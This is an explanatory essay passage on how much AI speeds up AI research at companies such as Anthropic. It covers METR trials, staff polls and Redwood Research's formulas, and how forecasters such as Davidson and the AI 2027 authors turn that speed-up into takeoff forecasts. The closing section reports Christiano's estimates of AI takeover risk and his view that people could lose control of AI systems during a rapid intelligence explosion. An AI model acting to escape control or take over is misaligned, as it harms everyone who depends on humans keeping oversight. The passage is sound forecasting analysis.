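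METR began a larger trial later in 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers from the first trial now appeared to be about 18% faster with AI, and new recruits about 4% faster, though both estimates were uncertain enough that AI may have had no effect. METR judged these results unreliable. Many developers were no longer willing to do half their work without AI, and some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. AI probably helped most on these tasks, so the trial would have underestimated the speedup. Developers had also started running several AI agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

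As AI becomes more useful, its usefulness therefore becomes harder to measure, because fewer people will agree to work without it. METR turned to other methods, including a survey of 349 technical workers in 2026. A survey can reach people who would never join a trial, but they have to estimate how long their work would have taken without tools they now use all day, which is the same kind of estimate that the developers got wrong in 2025.

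Anthropic staff reported a median uplift of about 4 in March 2026. By October the average was about 12, according to informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji. METR regarded these polls as very loose evidence, and there was no control group. Outside estimates from early 2026 were much lower. *My picture of the present in AI* put the uplift for research engineering at about 1.4 at the start of the year, rising to 1.6 at OpenAI and Anthropic shortly before the announcement of Mythos Preview.

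People's impressions can be checked against records of what they produce. Thomas Kwa of METR used Anthropic's reported eightfold increase in code per engineer to conclude that coding agents alone gave researchers an uplift above 2 (Kwa 2026). As a rough illustration, suppose that a researcher's output depends equally on code and on everything else. If code increases eightfold and the rest doesn't change, output is multiplied by the square root of 8, or about 2.8. If code has a weight of only a quarter instead of a half, output is multiplied by about 1.7.

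The calculation assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as before, which Anthropic doubts. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion. But even if the estimated uplift were reduced substantially, it would still be larger than the 4% or 18% in METR's second trial, and Anthropic's engineers now have far better models.

### From labour uplift to speed-up

People can mean very different things by an uplift of 4. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* distinguishes several.

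| Measure | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Serial labour acceleration | How many times faster would everyone have to work, without AI, to be as productive as they are now? |
| Parallel labour acceleration | How many times more staff would the company need, without AI, to be as productive as it is now? |
| Current work acceleration | How many times longer would last week's work have taken without AI? |
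| Fraction of work done by AI | What share of the code, for example, did AI write? |

Counting work that nobody would have done without AI, such as Claude's 800 fixes at Anthropic, can easily inflate estimates of current work acceleration. Parallel labour acceleration is larger than serial labour acceleration because ten people can't do in one day what one person does in ten days. If each doubling of staff speeds up research only 1.4-fold, a company needs about a hundred times as many people to go ten times as fast.

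Only serial labour acceleration converts directly into faster progress, and even then most of it is lost. Cotra starts from a doubling in the pace of progress and infers the uplift needed to produce it.

Cotra starts from the fact that models improve both because companies use more compute to train them and because researchers find better methods, which get more out of each unit of compute. AI speeds up only the second. If better methods normally provide two thirds of progress, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast to double the overall pace of progress while compute grows at the same rate. If they provide only half, they have to improve 3 times as fast. Since it isn't certain that progress has doubled or that AI is the only cause, she uses a range of 2 to 3.

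Finding better methods takes experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, and the compute for experiments doesn't grow faster than before, quadrupling labour only doubles the speed. So labour uplift has to be 4 to 9, the square of the acceleration in methods.

Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, while the human workforce keeps growing at about its old rate, which was enough to maintain only the old pace. Suppose labour is the only input, and staff numbers had to grow 2.3-fold a year to sustain the old pace. Labour would then have to grow 5.3-fold a year to sustain a pace twice as fast, so AI's uplift would have to grow 2.3-fold a year just to keep progress from slowing again. Cotra thinks that after several months of faster progress, the necessary uplift may be about 10. She points out that this is close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff report, though she considers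 the figure very uncertain.

She compares an uplift of 10 to a bubble in which every researcher experiences ten days for each day that passes outside. Anthropic probably couldn't have achieved the same effect by hiring any number of people.

Redwood Research had made a similar calculation in the spring, but without the last step. It gave labour an exponent of 0.55, as in the model Tadepalli later used, and assumed that better methods provide two thirds of progress. An uplift of 4 then makes research on methods about 2.15 times as fast and AI progress overall about 1.75 times as fast. Doubling the pace of progress takes an uplift of about 5.3. Redwood Research also reports that in a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, doubling the pace takes an uplift of about 8.

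When Anthropic released Mythos Preview, it gave a far higher figure, estimating that doubling progress would require an uplift roughly ten times what it was seeing. The staff it surveyed were reporting an uplift of 4, which implies a requirement of about 40. Redwood Research doubted that, and suspected that the survey might have captured general impressions rather than any exact measure of uplift. It guessed that the true uplift was about 1.55.

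The size of the exponent explains much of the disagreement. The table uses Redwood Research's formula. The middle exponent is the one Redwood prefers, and those on either side are the two others it finds somewhat plausible.

| Labour uplift | Speed-up with an exponent of 0.3 | With 0.55 | With 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55 (Redwood Research's guess in spring 2026) | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 4 (Anthropic staff in March 2026) | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
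| 10 (Cotra's estimate for late 2026) | 1.7 | 2.7 | 3.7 |
| 40 (Anthropic's apparent requirement) | 2.3 | 5.4 | 9.2 |

If labour's exponent is 0.3, doubling the pace takes an uplift of about 21, roughly two thirds of the way from Redwood Research's figure to Anthropic's on a logarithmic scale. For it to take Anthropic's 40, labour's exponent would have to be about 0.25, with compute for experiments accounting for the other 0.75. That isn't absurd, but it fits poorly with what METR found later. If staff were getting an uplift of 12 in October and progress had doubled mainly because of AI, doubling the pace can't have required an uplift of 40.

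The formula also lets us compare the top-down and bottom-up estimates. METR's central figures imply a speed-up of 1.7, which requires an uplift of only about 3.7 with the middle exponent, far below the 12 that staff report. Either staff overestimate their uplift about threefold, or labour counts for less than Redwood Research assumes, or new ideas have become harder to find, which has already offset much of the gain, as Cotra suggests. Given METR's experience with self-reports, some overestimation seems very likely.

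If labour counts for less, compute for experiments may soon become the limit. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes the doubling at Anthropic as evidence against the strictest version of this worry, in which research can go only as fast as its slowest-growing input. He argues that extra labour would then have made hardly any difference, because growth in compute hadn't accelerated. He still thinks compute could become a bottleneck later. But his argument works only if Anthropic's compute for experiments did not also start growing faster, and Tadepalli suspects it did. Monthly figures since October 2025 for how many chips Anthropic's researchers had for experiments would largely settle the question.

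## How is takeoff speed forecast from the rate of progress, and what do the forecasts say?

To forecast takeoff in the way Christiano suggested, forecasters first ask how long it would last if people did nearly all the research. They then work out how much AI would shorten it. The calculation has four steps:

1. Choose the levels of ability at which takeoff starts and ends.
2. Estimate *G*, the number of years it would take to get from one to the other at the human-driven rate.
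3. Estimate the speed-up at the start and how it rises along the way.
4. Divide each small stretch of progress by the speed-up at that point, and add up the resulting times.

If the speed-up were 5 throughout, ten years' worth of progress would take two years. But the speed-up should rise as AI improves, so the early stretches take longest. A simple assumption is that it rises geometrically, so that each further year's worth of progress multiplies it by the same factor. If it goes from *s*₀ to *s*₁, takeoff lasts

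*G* × (1/*s*₀ − 1/*s*₁) / ln(*s*₁/*s*₀) years.

| Speed-up at start and end | Length of takeoff if *G* is 4 years | If *G* is 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 1.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 1 to 20 | 1.3 years | 3.2 years |
| 2 to 10 | 1.0 years | 2.5 years |
| 2 to 20 | 0.8 years | 2.0 years |

*G* matters most, because doubling it doubles the length of takeoff. Doubling the starting speed-up from 1 to 2 shortens takeoff by 36%, while doubling the final speed-up from 10 to 20 shortens it by only 19%. The final speed-up has less effect because progress is already fast late in takeoff. When *G* is 4 and the speed-up rises from 1 to 10, the first half of the progress takes 14 months and the second half less than five.

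The length of takeoff also depends on how the speed-up rises from 1 to 10. If it rises in equal steps instead of equal multiples, it spends less time at low values, and takeoff lasts one year instead of 1.6.

### Davidson's model of 2023

Tom Davidson published an early, detailed forecast in January 2023, while working at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. In his model, as Astral Codex Ten describes it, takeoff starts when AI can do 20% of all human jobs, weighted by economic value, and ends when it can do all of them. Davidson measured the distance between these points in *effective compute*, the computing power used to train an AI, adjusted upwards for better software. He guessed that going from 20% to 100% of jobs would take between ten and a billion times as much effective compute, most likely about 10,000 times.

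Effective compute grows about tenfold a year in the early part of his central scenario, so closing a 10,000-fold gap would take four years at that pace. AI shortens that time by doing a growing share of the research and by attracting investment in larger training runs.

Davidson roughly estimated how strong the first effect could become. If 20,000 good researchers take two years to double the efficiency of AI software, a doubling takes 40,000 person-years of work. He supposed that new ideas would be 100 times harder to find by the time AI could do everything people can, so the next doubling would take 4 million person-years. Training an AI takes far more computing power than running it, so with a tenth of the chips that trained such a system, a company could run about 100 million copies. They would finish the next doubling in about two weeks, or roughly a month by Davidson's more cautious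 estimate.

The full model has 16 main inputs and about 50 minor ones, and Davidson ran it many times, drawing each input's value from a range. It allows for tasks that hold research back, with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.67, close to the 0.61 that Tadepalli used later. Davidson concluded that AI would go from 20% to 100% of jobs in about three years, reaching human level in 2043, and become superintelligent 1 to 12 months later.

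Alexander worried that forecasters adjust their inputs until the answer looks sensible. He suspected this had affected the forecast date more than the three-year takeoff, because few people in 2023 had a fixed opinion about how long takeoff would last. When he changed one input, the dates usually moved but the explosion still happened. The explosion disappeared when he assumed extra researchers added almost nothing, made bottlenecks nearly absolute, or chose the model's "conservative" settings.

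MIRI's objection is harder to test with a model like this. If someone invents a much better kind of AI, the amount of effective compute the old kind needs no longer matters. Davidson's model assumes smooth progress, so its smooth results are not evidence against a jump.

Some of the dates already look far too late. Davidson expected investors to recognise AI's potential around 2034, after which spending would grow as it does in wartime. Chan and colleagues report that by 2026 AI companies were investing a larger share of American output than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. The three-year estimate is still untested. It depends on the gap between AI that could do 20% of jobs and AI that could do all of them, and nobody has a good measure of how many jobs AI could do now.

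### AI 2027's takeoff of about a year

*AI 2027* is a scenario, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Its *Timelines Forecast* estimated when this process would start, partly by extrapolating METR's time horizons. To forecast what happens next, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) followed the four steps above almost exactly in *Takeoff Forecast*.

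Their takeoff starts with a "superhuman coder", which does all the coding in AI research as well as the best human coder. A company must be able to use 5% of its compute to run 30 times as many copies as it has researchers, each finishing tasks 30 times as fast as that coder. A "superhuman AI researcher" meets the same standard for all of AI research. A "superintelligent AI researcher" surpasses the best human researcher by twice the gap between a typical researcher and the best. Takeoff ends with superintelligence, which is far better than the best people at every intellectual task.

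| Stage | Years people would need (80% range) | Speed-up of software progress | Time by the formula above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman researcher | 4 (1.5–10), with a 15% chance of 0 | 5 to 25 | 4.8 months |
| Superhuman to superintelligent researcher | 19 (2.3–380) | 25 to 250 | 3.6 months |
| Superintelligent researcher to superintelligence | 95 (2.4–1,000,000) | 250 to 2,000 | 1.9 months |

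Using the central values, AI does 118 years' worth of research in ten months. Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation, which used the full ranges, gave a median of 13 months from the superhuman coder to superintelligence. At that median, if the superhuman coder arrived in March 2027, superintelligence would follow in April 2028.

Their human-only years assume a fixed number of researchers and a fixed stock of chips. Human-driven progress has usually depended on both growing quickly, so the figures are much larger than they would be at the usual rate. The forecast also leaves out growth in training compute during takeoff, which would shorten the takeoff further.

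The superhuman coder's speed-up is only 5 because coding is just one part of research. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought coding itself might go 100 times as fast, but researchers would still have to wait for experiments, interpret results and decide what to try next. The superhuman researcher's speed-up of 25 came mostly from surveys that asked AI researchers about hypothetical situations.

Kokotajlo and Lifland based their first human-only estimate on what a superhuman coder might lack. They gave a 15% chance that it would already be a superhuman researcher, or very close to one, and a 25% chance that it would need only new training environments, which people could build in about two years. The other 60% covered harder cases, in which training needed much more compute or people had to solve a scientific problem first. They guessed five years for each of those. Four forecasters at FutureSearch,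 a forecasting company, expected this first stage to take over six months with AI's help, while Kokotajlo and Lifland's median was under four months.

The first stage is 3% of the human work in the table but takes almost half the time. If a superhuman coder only doubled the pace of software progress, that stage would last nearly nine months instead of five. This is encouraging for Christiano's method, because the early speed-up is the part people can measure before takeoff.

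The estimates for the later stages are much more speculative. Nobody has seen an AI researcher far better than any person, so there is very little evidence for the figure of 95 years. If the last stage needed 950 years of human work instead of 95, and the speed-ups stayed the same, takeoff would last 17 months longer. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% range for the arrival of superintelligence ran from June 2027 to after 2100. In December 2025 they added a warning that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment", which they considered unavoidable.

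### How big could a software explosion be?

A few months later, Davidson and Tom Houlden published *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) with Forethought, a research organisation. They estimated how much progress AI would make in the year after it fully automated AI research, rather than choosing an end point. They thought there was about a 60% chance that more than three years of progress would happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten would. These are years of total progress at recent rates, so software would have to improve enough to make up for the lack of new hardware.

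The forecast depends on three inputs: the speed-up when automation is complete, the returns to research *r*, and how far software can improve before it approaches its limits. The table gives a rough version of the calculation. It assumes that software normally becomes 3.2 times as efficient each year, that software provides half of all AI progress, and that no effort is duplicated.

| Speed-up of software progress at full automation | Total progress in the first year if *r* is 0.8 | If *r* is 1 | If *r* is 1.2 |
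|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.3 years | 2 years | 3.9 years |
| 8 | 2.1 years | 4 years | Vertical after 8 months |

Software has to improve more than twice as fast as usual to replace the missing hardware growth and exceed the old pace. With a starting speed-up of 8, even an *r* of 1 is enough to pass three years' worth of progress. Reaching ten years' worth usually requires *r* to stay above 1 for a long time, and the limits of software matter in that case.

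Chan and colleagues made a similar estimate. If *r* stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 and nothing else slowed research, AI progress would become ten times as fast as it is today within about a year and a half of full automation.

Both results depend on estimates of *r*, whose main weakness is that they come from years when compute was growing quickly. Davidson and Houlden's third input is even harder to check, because people can only guess how much software could improve on a given set of chips.

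### Three revisions in a year

Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues have kept revising their forecast, mostly the date when takeoff starts. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than their earlier model did, largely because they now expected AI to speed up research less before that point.

Three months later, the forecasts moved part of the way back. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median forecast for the arrival of an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The change came partly from a new version of METR's time horizons and from results for newly tested models.

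METR's assessment of Anthropic then led to the largest revision. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took the assessment to mean that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as before. Less than three months earlier, their own model's probability of a speed-up that large by November was below 4%, even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive in the group.

Others were surprised too. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. So if METR is right about Anthropic, the December 2025 revision went in the wrong direction on the point that did most to justify it.

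According to Lifland and colleagues, progress was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario by this measure, but the software speed-up was less than half of what Kokotajlo and Lifland had expected from a superhuman coder. They had expected software to improve 5 times as fast as usual. A speed-up of 1.7 in overall AI progress implies 2 times if software normally provides two thirds of progress, or 2.4 times if it provides half. The comparison supports their forecast of the early acceleration, but the year-long takeoff hasn't begun, so its length is untested.

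Lifland and colleagues then used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive. They now defined this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely solely on AI researchers than have the world's best human team without AI.

| Method | What it relies on | Estimated date |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the rise in research taste, the ability to choose good experiments, in a straight line | The recent pace of AI progress, with no further acceleration | July or September 2027 |
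| Extend labour uplift exponentially | What staff report about their own work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend levels of automation | Anthropic's record of how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the extra uplift from each point on the capability index | The index, with staff reports or an assumption that uplift began in the past year | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model | An assumption that a software explosion happens | Some time in 2027 |
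| Their full model, keeping only runs that match METR | A speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

All of them now expect this to happen in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They also give a chance of between 35% and 65% that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

The dates agree fairly well, but the methods are much less independent than they look in the table, because most depend on METR's assessment or on Anthropic's own figures. METR's lower estimate, which includes models from all developers, implies a speed-up of only about 1.3x.

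This makes a modest difference to the length of takeoff. If *G* is 4 and the final speed-up is 10, starting from 1.3 instead of 1.7 lengthens takeoff from 13 months to 16. It affects the starting date more, because that date depends on how quickly the speed-up has been rising. When Lifland and colleagues also required their model to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the model gave a later date than February 2027, because the speed-up rose more slowly than in most runs that matched the November figure alone.

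Another problem with the February date is that it relies only on the runs that match METR, which are few and unusual because the model gave such a large speed-up a low probability. If the model was wrong about something that none of its settings cover, those runs are wrong about it too. Lifland and colleagues looked for an explanation of their mistake but couldn't reach a firm conclusion.

The straight-line method in the first row has a different weakness. It relies on METR's measurements of progress on well-specified tasks, which may miss abilities such as research taste. In the typical run that matched METR's figure, AI had the taste of an average researcher at the company by September 2026. Yet in Anthropic's test in the spring, its models rarely improved on a researcher's strong choices. If taste is improving more slowly than test scores, the real date is later than this method predicts.

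### Superintelligence within a year?

Cotra drew the most dramatic conclusion from METR's assessment, writing that if the acceleration compounds, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year". By her estimate, researchers at Anthropic already do in about a month what used to take them most of a year. Better AI will speed them up further, which will bring better AI sooner. In *Crunch time is now more than ever*, Häggström (2026) takes her wording as an admission that the extrapolation is too simple, but still finds the situation alarming.

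A simple calculation shows how compounding could lead to a wait of around a year, and how much that depends on how the speed-up changes from here. Suppose the speed-up has risen from 1 to 2 over the last two years' worth of progress. It could stay at 2, keep rising by 0.5 with each year's worth of progress, or keep doubling with every two years' worth.

| Progress still needed, at the human-driven rate | Time if the speed-up stays at 2 | If it keeps rising by equal steps | If it keeps doubling |
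|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 2 years | 1.4 years | 1.1 years |
| 10 years | 5 years | 2.5 years | 1.4 years |
| 50 years | 25 years | 5.2 years | 1.4 years |

If superintelligence is four years' worth of progress away, the three rules' forecasts differ by less than a year. If it is 50 years' worth away, one rule gives 25 years and another gives 17 months. We can't use past measurements to choose between the rules, because all three give the same results up to now.

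When the speed-up keeps doubling, the distance almost stops mattering, because any amount of progress takes at most 17 months. In the earlier examples, doubling *G* doubled the answer because the final speed-up was fixed, but here the final speed-up rises with the distance. This is also why the last stage in the *AI 2027* forecast adds so little time despite needing 95 years of human work. For a distant end point, the most important input is how quickly the speed-up grows.

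Cotra's extrapolation therefore needs the compounding to continue well beyond the observed range. It could slow if the supply of chips is fixed or if new ideas become harder to find. The last tasks to be automated may also be unusually difficult. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that small changes in how fast things accelerate can make a dramatic difference to the date.

Anthropic's record of automation shows the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Chan and colleagues report that AI completed 1% of the company's research work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026, and 26% in August. A straight line through those two points reaches 100% in November 2027. An S-shaped curve, which many technologies follow as they spread, would reach 90% around January 2027 and then flatten. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation from more of Anthropic's data, in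 which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of the year.

### When nobody works without AI

Kokotajlo and Lifland define the speed-up by imagining a leading company that can't use any AI developed after 2024 to improve its software. If one week of real progress would take that company five weeks, the speed-up is 5. No such company exists to compare against. METR already had trouble finding programmers who would do half their work without AI, and before long few people may remember how quickly research used to go.

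An error in the human-driven rate does not change a simple forecast, because it changes *G* and the speed-up by the same factor and the two changes cancel out. Suppose AI needs another 12 doublings of its time horizon to reach the end point, and the horizon currently doubles every four months. If the human-driven rate was one doubling every seven months, *G* is seven years and the speed-up is 1.75. If people alone would also have managed a doubling every four months, *G* is four years and the speed-up is 1. Dividing *G* by the speed-up gives four years at the present pace in both cases.

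Forecasters still need the human-driven rate to predict whether the pace will rise. If AI has caused a 1.75-fold speed-up, better AI should speed up progress further, but there is no such reason to expect further acceleration if the speed-up came from a new training method. METR's guess that AI causes 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic therefore matters more to the forecast than its estimate that progress has nearly doubled, and is much harder to check.

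The errors don't cancel in forecasts like *AI 2027*, which set later speed-ups as multiples of what people could do alone. If people could do research twice as fast as the forecasters thought, a 25-fold speed-up would mean twice as much progress each month. Forecasters could avoid this by recording the pace of progress directly, in doublings or index points per month, along with how it changes as AI takes over more of the work. They would still have to decide how many doublings or points lie between today's AI and superintelligence, and no test yet measures that distance for an ability beyond any person's.

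### A gradual process and a short wait

Forecasters who have seen the same evidence still disagree by many years. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) records a discussion between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, one of the economists behind the 2023 analysis of explosive growth. Kokotajlo thinks an intelligence explosion will more likely than not produce AI more capable than any human expert before 2029. Erdil puts the chance at around 20%, and his median date for full automation is 2040. They agreed that the difference between their probabilities wasn't huge, since a 20% chance is already enough to require a serious plan.

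Mowshowitz thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is slightly less likely than not. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than a possibility. But unless someone slows development down, he would be surprised if nothing close to such a researcher existed by the end of 2028.

Christiano's own forecast is now one of the shorter ones. He warned in Toronto of a high risk of AI takeover within three years. In November 2026 he told Patel that the risk over the next year alone was closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly more than 10% if developers went ahead at full speed without precautions that slowed them down. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises his view as a 50% chance of a disastrous end if people press ahead as fast as they can.

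These are judgements and don't come from a published model, but they fit the boring picture well. With four years' worth of progress to go and a speed-up that rises from 2 to 10, the formula gives a takeoff of one year without any sudden step. Whether that year ends in a takeover depends on things the formula doesn't include. Christiano thinks people would quite likely lose control of the systems during a rapid intelligence explosion. He also thinks it would be hard to slow down partway through, because companies' security is too weak to stop others from stealing a powerful system or the methods for building it.
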